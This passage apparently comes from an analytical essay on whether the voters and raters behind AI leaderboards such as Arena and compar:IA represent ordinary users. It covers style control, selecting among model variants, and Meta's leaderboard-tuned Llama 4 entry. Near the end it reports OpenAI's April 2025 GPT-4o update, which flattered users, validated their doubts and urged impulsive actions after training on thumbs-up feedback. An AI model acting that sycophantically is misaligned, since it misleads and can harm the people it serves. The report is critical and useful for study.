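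The demographic traits improved the predictions somewhat for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but the ID number improved them much more. The traits hardly helped with people who weren't in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the improvement for people in the training data to raters with a combination of traits that nobody else shared. The traits identified these raters as an ID number would, and the model had learned their personal habits. Predictions for raters with common combinations did not consistently improve.

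In PRISM's data, information about participants also did little to improve predictions of which AI answers they preferred. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used features of the answers and which model had written them to predict which of two answers a participant had rated higher, and were right 65.8% of the time. Adding demographic traits and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, as can happen when a method fits chance patterns in the data. No other information about the person raised accuracy by more than 0.13 points, whereas a better statistical method with no personal information raised it by 1.11.

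Chen and colleagues found stable differences in participants' tastes, above all in how much they liked longer answers. If those differences follow a normal distribution, the estimates imply that about one participant in eleven preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to identify who those people were.

Tailoring a model to a person's own ratings may add little to training it on everyone's. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants two years later to try four versions of a small Llama model. After one answer from each, participants chose the original model 22.0% of the time, the version trained on everyone's PRISM ratings 28.5%, and the version also tailored to their own ratings 31.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the pooled ratings. Both trained versions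 also wrote longer answers, which accounts for much of their advantage.

Other work on how people rate texts supports this. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier research in which individual raters often differed more than demographic groups did, and Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini note in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) that people's past ratings or values predict their judgements better than demographic labels do. However, Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic traits improved predictions but raters' ID numbers did not. Orlikowski and colleagues' own data covered only Americans, and most of it concerned tweets, emails and Reddit comments rather than AI answers.

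### Small individual effects and group averages

Weak prediction of individuals is compatible with HUMAINE's age differences. Suppose that half of raters are younger and half are older, and that the younger ones prefer model A to model B in 55% of comparisons and the older ones in 45%. Someone who guesses a rater's vote without knowing their age will be right half the time. Knowing the rater's age raises that to only 55%, and age explains 1% of the variance in the votes. Yet on the 400-point scale, A leads by 35 points among younger raters and trails by 35 among older ones, a 70-point swing that is nearly three times the spread of Arena's top ten.

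The rest of the variance comes from the particular answers being compared, personal taste and carelessness. These largely determine how one person votes but mostly cancel out over thousands of votes, while a tendency shared by a group does not.

Prediction accuracy can miss a difference between groups. If 60% of younger people and 52% of older people prefer A, the best guess for everyone is A, regardless of age. A study that measures only how often its guesses are right, as Chen and colleagues mainly did, would find no benefit from knowing raters' ages, despite the gap of 8 percentage points.

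*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) gives a real example of this contrast, in which people judged whether tweets were sexist. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving at most 8% for differences between the raters. But the odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white rater. These odds imply that if 20% of white raters would call a tweet sexist, about 58% of Black raters would. Gender, age and education made no significant difference.

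Averages can hide disagreement too. Occhipinti and colleagues show a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. Both groups had the same average rating, but the men all chose the middle of the scale or just below it, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it extremely offensive. Suppose the same people compared it with a second comment that all eight rated slightly less offensive than the men rated the first. All four men would pick the first comment as more offensive, and the women would split evenly. This is only an illustration with eight people, but it shows that groups with equal average ratings can produce different win rates.

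Because demographics predict preferences only weakly, a demographic skew is likely to do limited harm. In the example of younger and older people, a rater pool with 25 percentage points too many young people would shift a model's win rate by only 2.5 points, which could change the order of closely ranked models but would have little other effect.

### Enthusiasts within each group

Recruiting enough people of each age doesn't ensure that they resemble others their age. Prolific's participants have signed up to do online studies for money, and those who return for several studies about AI may be especially interested in it. In *PRISM-X*, 32.3% of the returning participants used AI models daily by September 2025, and only 2.1% had never used one. The share who used AI daily was nearly as high as the share of American voters who used ChatGPT weekly in Epoch AI's poll. The two groups come from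 different countries and answered different questions, but PRISM's participants were probably heavier users than the public.

Arena's volunteers may be even more unusual, in a way that their age and politics wouldn't show. If enthusiasts have different tastes from other people their age, giving Arena's young voters their correct share of the total would not remove that difference. HUMAINE can't measure it because everyone in the study was recruited through Prolific. Comparing HUMAINE's ranking with Arena's wouldn't isolate it either, because the two also differ in prompts, conversation length and pay.

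Including experience with AI didn't improve Chen and colleagues' predictions, which is weak evidence that such experience matters little. But people can use AI every day at work without following new releases, and a gap too small to help predict one person's vote can still change the order of models on a leaderboard.

A direct test would show the same answers to volunteers from a voting site and to a random sample of the public. With one vote per person, about 1,600 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the groups in one model's win rate against a closely matched model. HUMAINE's roughly 24,000 comparisons would have been enough to test seven pairs of models this way.

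## What live leaderboards show

Without such a test, the main evidence about volunteers comes from the millions of votes they have cast on public sites. But these voters chose to take part, wrote their own prompts and seldom judged the same answers as anyone else. Researchers have split the votes by subject, adjusted them for how the answers look and compared one site with another. The rankings change each time, but it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from who voted.

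### Rankings by subject

In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Jung, Lee and colleagues sorted 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025, by the subject of the prompt. A clustering program grouped the prompts into 400 narrow topics, which the researchers arranged into 53 subjects with an AI model's help. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI.

They then ranked the models by win rate, leaving out ties, and compared the ranking in each subject with the overall one. The correlation was over 0.93 for home maintenance, applied engineering and servers, but 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for web page design and 0.60 for data processing. As a rough guide, two rankings with a correlation of 0.93 put 89% of pairs of models in the same order, and two with a correlation of 0.60 put 71% in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

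Some models ranked very differently on particular kinds of prompts than they did overall. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics. Kimi K2, from Moonshot, another Chinese company, fell 16 places on prompts about political and historical disputes.

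The mathematics result is solid. MiniMax-M1 won 138 of its decisive votes there and lost 30, which puts it more than eight standard errors above its win rate on other subjects. The 53 models and 53 subjects make about 2,800 combinations, and chance alone would rarely put even the most extreme of these more than four standard errors out. Kimi K2's fall is much less certain. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 disputed prompts, so each model supplied only about 44 answers on average, and a win rate from 44 votes has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The researchers also picked out Kimi K2 because it fell furthest, which makes it more likely that chance contributed to the fall.

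LMArena's *Arena Explorer* warns against comparing win rates between models that have faced different opponents, so Jung and colleagues' overall ranking is doubtful. The shifts in rank between subjects are less affected, because a model should face much the same opponents in every subject.

Rankings can differ between subjects because models are better at some subjects than others or because different people vote. To explain Claude's success in data processing, Jung and colleagues had an AI model compare the winning and losing answers. The model's explanation, that Claude was correct and precise with structured data, is plausible, but no one asked the voters why they preferred Claude's answers.

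To check votes on mathematics, the researchers had two AI models mark the answers to problems with a definite solution. The models agreed on how to mark both answers in 2,143 cases. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and the voter picked the right one 74% of the time. Voters made mistakes on calculations such as discounts, taxes and square roots, which people often give to a chatbot because they don't want to do them. In another 67% of cases, both answers were right, and voters still preferred one of them more than half the time, which suggests that votes depend partly on how an explanation reads.

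Jung and colleagues also worry that a model could gain by sharing the politics of the largest group of voters. Their data neither show this nor rule it out. One-sided answers beat balanced ones in 54% of 81 decisive comparisons (95% interval: 44% to 65%). Voters on opposite sides could each be favoring answers they agree with, and their votes could cancel out in the total. This can't be checked because the data don't include the voters' opinions.

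### How the mix of prompts affects the ranking

Caoui combined the same votes with 106,134 from the summer of 2024 and sorted them into the categories that OpenAI's researchers had used for ChatGPT. Mathematics and coding made up 21% of Arena's English comparisons. From 2024 to 2025, their share fell from 25% to 17% on Arena and from 12% to 5.1% of conversations on ChatGPT, so they went from about twice as common on Arena as on ChatGPT to more than three times as common.

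Caoui's 17% and Jung and colleagues' 30% are both estimates of how technical Arena's prompts are, based on the same 2025 votes. Jung and colleagues included every language and counted questions about AI, such as which language model to use, while Caoui counted only English requests for help with mathematics or code. Such estimates depend heavily on these definitions.

To find out what voters reward, Caoui gave each answer an appeal that adds up the effects of its formatting, readability and tone and of its model's scores on standard tests. The weight on each feature depends on the prompt p:

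appeal = β(p) × coding score + weighted sum of other features + chance

β was positive for mathematics and coding prompts but negative for writing, casual conversation and requests for information, so on those last three kinds of prompt people tended to prefer models with lower coding scores, other things being equal. Higher scores on knowledge tests raised a model's appeal on every kind of prompt.

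An invented example shows how much the mix of prompts could matter. Suppose a strong coding model beats its rival in 60% of technical votes and 48% of all others. If 17% of prompts are technical, as on Arena in 2025, the two models tie. If only 5.1% are technical, as on ChatGPT, the coding model wins 48.6% of votes and trails by about 10 points on the 400-point scale. This gap is small, but larger than the 7 points that separated Arena's top two models in November 2026. The same calculation applies to a pool with too many technical people.

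The negative weights don't prove that training a model to code makes it a worse writer. Caoui compared about 100 existing models, and those with high coding scores may differ from the rest in ways that the tests don't measure. Caoui also found that voters liked reasoning models less than other models with the same test scores. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and Caoui attributes the result to their slowness, but Arena's data don't include response times.

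When Caoui estimated what better models are worth to consumers, he replaced Arena's mix of prompts with ChatGPT's but still used the preferences of Arena's voters. He expects these voters, who are researchers, engineers and early adopters, to notice small differences in quality or formatting more than most people would, which would make his estimated effects too large for the general public.

### Expert prompts

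Arena Expert ranks models on the hardest prompts, but the voters are not necessarily experts, so the ranking may not show what experts prefer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company identifies expert prompts by their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. Only 5.5% of prompts qualify, compared with about a third for the older "Hard" category. Neither the changelog nor LMArena's analysis of the results mentions any check of the voters' own knowledge.

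LMArena compared 139 models' scores on expert prompts with their scores on the general ranking, as of 1 December 2025. The typical reasoning model scored 15 points higher on expert prompts, and the typical model without extended reasoning scored 9 points lower. This 24-point difference would raise a 50% win rate to 53%. The difference fits Scale AI's finding that extended reasoning gave models little advantage on Showdown, where most prompts are everyday ones.

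But reasoning models also tend to be newer, so some of the 24 points may reflect general progress. LMArena found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models gained on expert prompts while several of their older ones lost ground. The pattern also had exceptions. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 11 points lower on expert prompts. The version of Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning gained 85 points, the most of any model, while its reasoning version gained about 52.

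The contrast is most striking between the same Claude model and xAI's Grok 4.1. On the general ranking, Claude had 1,460 points and Grok had 1,465, practically a tie. On expert prompts, Claude led by 1,545 to 1,440, which corresponds to a win rate of about 65%. However, Claude Opus 4.5 had joined the leaderboard only five days before the analysis. If it had 5,000 votes by then, about 275 would have been on expert prompts, and its expert score would have a margin of error of about 40 points. Chance could then easily explain the difference between Claude's two versions, though probably not all of Claude's lead over Grok.

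### Style control

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which estimates what the ranking would be if answers did not differ in length or formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + γz)))

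Here a and b are the models' scores, z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ measures how strongly voters reward that difference. For length,

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

Dividing by the sum gives 20 extra words a large effect when the other answer has 20 words and a very small effect when it has 500. Headings, bold text and lists each have their own z and γ, and a single fit estimates all the γs and the models' scores.

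If A's answers are three times as long as B's, z is 0.5. With a γ of 0.4, length adds 0.2 to A's advantage, so A wins 55% of the votes when the models' scores are equal. Without style control, the same votes would give A a lead of 35 points.

When Li and colleagues applied the method, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, dropped below most of the leading large ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Answer length had by far the largest effect. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later extended the adjustment to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds.

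The adjustment can remove too much. Because every model has its own score, the fit estimates γ from how people vote when a model writes more or less than usual. It then applies γ to the lasting difference between a wordy model and a terse one. But a model's longer answers may also have more substance, in which case γ includes some credit for substance. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better, and acknowledge that their analysis is observational.

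Style control also doesn't make the voters more representative. The γs measure the voters' average taste. If the target population likes bold text half as much as the voters do, its ranking should keep half of the bonus for bold text, but style control removes all of it. The adjusted ranking suits people who are indifferent to style, and there may be few of them. Tastes in style also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects on answers that draw on a web search, and it left its search leaderboard unadjusted while it studied those effects.

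### Changes in how Arena collects votes

Arena's rules can also change a ranking. After a redesign in May 2025, people could vote and then continue the same conversation with two new models, both of which received the winning answer from the previous round. According to LMArena (2025), about 70% of votes were the first in their session. Including the later votes lowered every Gemini model's score and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. LMArena examined two Gemini 2.5 models more closely and found that their scores fell less when the previous winner was also a Gemini model, so a model's score depends partly on which model won the previous round.

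In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons, and since May it has counted those votes. This brings in people who might never have voted otherwise, which could make the voters more like ordinary users. But according to Arena, the new votes come with longer and harder prompts, more of them about coding, so the prompts behind the leaderboard now resemble what people ask ChatGPT even less.

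The new votes also favoured the answer on the left and models made by the same company as the model the voter had been chatting with. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the formula, as it does for style.

### A French-speaking electorate

Compar:IA, a site that the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened in October 2024, draws different voters from Arena. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), who run the site, report in *compar:IA* that it had more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French. As on Arena, people write their own prompts and compare two unnamed models, but compar:IA avoids technical language and requires no account.

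The audience, which Termignon and colleagues describe as general and predominantly French-speaking, includes many pupils and students. Science, technology and education accounted for 32% of the topics, perhaps because teachers use the site in class. The operators expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through Pix, a national platform for learning digital skills. That is about five times the number of people who had ever visited the site before.

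Termignon and colleagues see the data as a record of spontaneous public engagement because voters receive no payment or prizes. That description doesn't fit pupils doing an exercise, though it may fit most other voters. The share of pupils is unknown because the site doesn't record age or occupation.

The first public ranking appeared in November 2025. A French model, Mistral Medium 3.1, came first, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was outside the top ten.

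*Popularity, Bias, and Sovereignty*, from aivancity, a French school that teaches AI, criticizes this result. It objects that voters reward fluency and a warm tone without checking facts, and that models trained on more French have an advantage. The school has an interest in the matter, because it recommends its own ranking as the most unbiased available in French. The first objection also applies to Arena, as the mathematics votes show. The second is weaker, because someone who wants answers in French has good reason to prefer a model that writes good French. National loyalty probably doesn't explain Mistral's success, since voters see the models' names only after voting.

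The site's operators claim less for the ranking than its critics suggest. Termignon and colleagues say that the choice of prompts, the user population and self-selection all influence the votes, and that the positions are indicative rather than definitive.

### Adjusting the French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models to test how far presentation affects this ranking. They adjusted the scores once for formatting alone (headings, lists, bold text, code blocks and emoji) and once for formatting plus length, readability, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure.

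Bold text was the type of formatting most strongly linked to winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other had 19% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into a win rate of about 54%. When the formula included all the features, the increase fell to 11%, because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%.

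The link with bold text was much weaker among people who had sent more than one message before voting (3%, compared with 16% for everyone else). They may have learned enough about the models to ignore the formatting. They may also differ from other voters and ask different questions, since users choose whether to continue.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell 48 places and Mistral Large fell 33, while GPT-5.3 rose 43. Adjusting for formatting alone raised GPT-5.3 only 18 places, so a model's rank can depend heavily on which features are adjusted for.

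The effect was just as large on the live site, which uses style control by default. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first with style control and 47th without it. Mistral Medium 3.1, the winner of the first ranking, was 28th with style control and second without it.

Anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to be the better model will find the adjusted ranking more believable. Zilinskas and colleagues tested that impression by comparing the raw and adjusted rankings with outside rankings, some from Arena and others from tests with right answers. These tests included the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The table gives the rank correlations.

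| Outside ranking | Models in common | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Arena, unadjusted | 49 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Arena, with style control | 49 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Arena, French prompts, unadjusted | 40 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The raw French votes agree fairly well with the tests. The correlation of 0.72 means that about three quarters of the pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings, so voters probably don't judge models on charm alone.

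Adjusting for formatting did not bring the ranking closer to measured ability. The raw ranking correlated more strongly than the adjusted one with all seven tests that Zilinskas and colleagues used, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The tests share many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 3.1, the models whose places changed most, were not among the 38 models matched with the Epoch index in the main comparison, so that comparison can't show whether the raw or adjusted position of each is more accurate.

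Adjusting for formatting slightly increased agreement with Arena, but again the increase could be due to chance. Even a clear increase would not have shown that the adjusted ranking was more accurate, because Arena also ranks models by volunteers' votes, and voters on the two sites could share biases.

The full adjustment reduced agreement with six of the seven tests and with every Arena ranking in the study. Only the drop in agreement with Arena's unadjusted ranking was larger than chance would easily produce, but the pattern suggests that length and vocabulary partly reflect quality. Models that format more also have higher raw scores, which could mean that voters reward formatting or that better models organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment in which people see the same content with and without the formatting can settle this. Until then,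 they recommend that sites publish both adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Mistral Medium 3.1 may have led the French ranking because French speakers have different tastes from Arena's voters, because it writes better French, because it suits school questions, or because it faced weaker opponents. Its fall to 28th under style control shows that much of its raw position was associated with the length and formatting of its answers, but it doesn't show whether these made the answers more useful.

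In the table, compar:IA's ranking has nearly the same raw correlation with Arena's ranking for French prompts (0.78) as with its general ranking (0.79). If language were the main difference between the sites, the French correlation should be higher. But Arena has far fewer votes on French prompts, which makes that ranking noisier and lowers its correlation with any other. The French comparison also covers fewer models. Splitting Arena's own votes by language, as Moondra and colleagues did, doesn't isolate the effect of language either.

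The choice of models also affects the rankings. In February 2026 compar:IA offered 104 models, only 29 of them proprietary, and Zilinskas and colleagues could match at most 49 of compar:IA's models with Arena's. Leaving out the unmatched models makes the ranks comparable, but each site still calculated its scores from comparisons among all the models it offers. The unmatched models can therefore change the order of two shared models, as green did for red and blue in the three-colour example.

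Researchers could hold the voters constant by comparing the same person's votes on different subjects. Neither compar:IA's data nor Arena's 2025 data allow this, because they don't track people from one visit to the next. Arena's 2024 data identify users by anonymous codes, but the 49,382 people in them cast only about two votes each.

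## When developers select a model on one group's votes

In variant selection, the raters' preferences determine which version of a new model everyone else can use. How much users gain or lose depends on how closely they agree with the raters about the versions being compared.

### What the pool's favourite is worth to users

Suppose a developer makes N versions. Each would get one score from the rater pool and another from the users, and both scores count standard deviations above or below the average version. If the two scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of ρ, a version that scores x with the pool will score ρx with the users on average. The developer keeps the version with the highest pool score, so

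users' expected gain = ρ × pool's expected gain

The pool's expected gain is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution.

| Versions tested | Pool's gain | Users' gain if ρ = 0.9 | Users' gain if ρ = 0.5 | Users' gain if ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.28 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.77 | −0.46 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.02 | 1.12 | −0.67 |

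Meta tested 27 private versions before Llama 4, and the pool's favourite among that many would score about 2 standard deviations above the pool's average. If the versions' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in both the pool and the users, that is 20 points above average for the pool. If the two groups' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the same version would be about 10 points above average for the users. Selecting on the votes of a fairly unrepresentative pool is therefore still better for users than picking a version at random. It does harm if the correlation is negative, or if the developer follows the votes instead of a better guide.

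A negative correlation is plausible among versions of one model, because they have similar abilities and may differ mainly in manner. Rankings from different sites do agree fairly well, and the French ranking and Arena's, for instance, had a correlation of nearly 0.8. But those rankings cover models of very different ability, and almost everyone notices such large differences.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the versions differ in general quality, which everyone values equally, with a standard deviation of 5 points. They also differ in chattiness, and one standard deviation more of it adds 10 points among the raters but costs 5 among the users. The correlation between the two groups' scores is then

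(5² − 10 × 5) / √((5² + 10²)(5² + 5²)) = −0.32

and the best of 27 versions gains about 22 points with the raters while losing 4 or 5 with the users. If general quality had a standard deviation of 50 points, as it might among models from many companies and several years, the same tastes would give a correlation of 0.96. The same pool of raters can therefore be a good guide for a customer choosing between companies and a bad one for a developer choosing between drafts.

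The version with the highest score has usually benefited from luck. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes leaves a standard error of about 11 points. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner among 27 will appear to be about 30 points above average, but its lead will shrink to about 13 points in a new round of voting. If true scores among voters and users have a correlation of 0.5, the winner will be only about 7 points above average for users. New votes from the same pool would remove the 17 points due to luck, but not the 6-point gap due to differences in taste between voters and users.

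### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1,417 on LMArena. That put it in second place, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o.

Testers soon noticed that the model on the voting site was not the one that developers could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". The site's operators then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. The operators also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd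 by 12 April.

The site promised new rules and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta told The Verge, in heise online's paraphrase, that it experiments with all kinds of versions. No rule specifically forbade a customised entry, and the model's full name on the site included the word "Experimental".

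Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed complaints about uneven quality to services that had not yet set the models up properly. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit." According to The Decoder, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

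The voters didn't cause Maverick's fall from 2nd to 32nd, because voters on the same site judged both versions. Meta could still have entered one model and released another if the voters had been a perfect sample of the public. Meta also didn't impose the voters' tastes on the developers who downloaded Maverick, since they got the version that voters liked less.

The case shows that a developer can move a model far up a ranking by tuning it for the people who vote. The drop of 30 places exaggerates the change, though, because neighbouring models often had very close scores, as The Decoder points out. Style control lowered the tuned version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain only part of its success. The rest might have come from its tone or from better answers. Nobody showed both versions to a sample of ordinary users, who might have liked the chatty one as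 much as the voters did.

It is also unclear how much Meta gained by choosing among versions. Singh and colleagues counted another 16 private Meta entries on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images, bringing the total to 43, but they could not see the scores. Picking the luckiest or best-liked of many versions may account for much of the 1,417-point score, or the tuning may account for nearly all of it.

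### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that month, Singh and colleagues objected that a developer could test many versions in private, publish the best one's score and withdraw the others. In one of their simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer enters several versions and the other developer enters only one.

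The paper's estimates of the advantage are inconsistent. It gives the gain from 10 versions as about 100 points in a summary, but the gain from 20 versions as about 50 in the main text. By the table above, the first would require versions with a standard deviation of 65 points and the second only 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily and that it determines the result. The objection is correct, so the simulation can't show how much any real developer gained.

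In a March 2025 experiment on the live site, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 points and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them.

LMArena answered, correctly, that the gap was ordinary noise because the two scores had overlapping margins of error. With margins of about 21 points on each score, the scores of two identical models will differ by 12 points on average. But a developer who can publish the higher score and discard the lower one gains about 6 points on average from this noise with two copies, and more with additional copies. Singh and colleagues were therefore right that choosing between the results afterwards biases the published score, even though, as LMArena said, the site had measured both copies properly.

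A second pair of entries were different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B. Both had been final candidates for release, and each was slightly better on some of Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1,097 points with voters and the other 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. This gap is a little over two standard errors, so the voters probably preferred the first version, though one pair is weak evidence. This is a realistic example of variant selection, where a company's own tests don't show which version is better and the votes decide. Whether that helps the company's customers depends on whether they share the preferences of Arena's voters.

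LMArena estimates a much smaller advantage. It calculates that 50 private tests add about 11 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, and that the advantage shrinks to zero as new votes come in. A rough check gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 5 or 6 points, depending on how many votes are ties, and the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would score 12 to 14 points too high.

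The 11 points therefore seem to measure only luck. If the versions differ in their appeal to voters, the winner keeps that part of its lead as new votes arrive. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because any lasting gain must come from a better model and "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." This argument depends on Arena's voters representing the people who will use the model. If they don't, new votes only confirm that the developer has found the version Arena's voters like best.

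The parties also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh, Nan and colleagues presented the same findings at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI research conference.

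The site has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The policy it published in September 2025 is stricter in that it covers every model first tested anonymously, but it requires only "enough fresh votes" and gives no number. By April 2026, Arena also required developers who offer a model there before its public release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

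These rules address the role of luck in a winning score and Meta's substitution of one model version for another, but developers may still test several versions and release the one that Arena's voters prefer.

### Training on the voters' data

A developer can fit a model to a group of voters more closely by training it on their data than by choosing between finished versions. To estimate the effect of such training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts written by visitors to Arena. GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

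| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 200 points on the 400-point scale, while general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can overfit to Arena, improving results there without making a model better elsewhere. LMArena objects that the experiment can't show a gain in Arena scores because no person voted in it. ArenaHard's rankings match Arena's very closely across existing models, but the match might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's data.

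The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the voters' tastes. The data from Arena replaced a mixture that covered instructions, mathematics, code and many languages, so the copies with more Arena data also had more practice on prompts like those in the test. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A fair test of taste would be to train two copies on the same prompts, one with Arena's votes and the other with votes from the general public, and have both groups judge the results.

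The flat MMLU scores don't settle the matter either, because people can prefer a model's answers for good reasons, such as clearer explanations, that a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure. The experiment does suggest that prompts from one site help a developer do well there. Those prompts are also skewed toward certain subjects. In a sample of 33,000 Arena questions that Singh and colleagues cite, dozens mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer.

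### The GPT-4o update

A developer can avoid relying on unusual volunteers by testing versions of a model on its own users. OpenAI did this in April 2025 and still released a version that it withdrew within days.

The update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, reached users on 24 and 25 April. It made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

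OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal to training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update after its automatic evaluations generally looked good, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

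OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the new version at length. These testers knew the company's written principles for how its models should behave. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the users' approval despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

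The rater pool was probably not the main problem. The people in the A/B test were users of the product, so their preferences should have been close to those of other users. Some selection bias is possible, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the testers, and users who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings may differ from those who don't. But nothing in the company's accounts suggests that its testers liked flattery more than other users do.

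The problem more likely lies in what a quick rating measures. Someone who has drafted an angry email to a colleague may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises it, and see the harm only a week later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, similarly concludes that the company had focused on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

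The formula for variant selection also applies here if ρ is the correlation between people's immediate ratings and their eventual benefit. A perfectly representative sample of users, rating answers in the same way, would not change that correlation. Collecting more ratings, or weighting them by age and country, would have made OpenAI more confident in the same decision.

Votes also barely reflect how strongly people feel, so a large minority could have hated the new version without changing the result. OpenAI has published no figures from the test, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened. The company acknowledged that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

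The testers who sensed a problem were far less representative than the users who approved, because OpenAI valued them for their knowledge of its principles. This one episode is not enough to conclude that developers should trust such experts over their users, because companies write long public accounts of updates that go wrong but seldom of those that go well despite testers' doubts.

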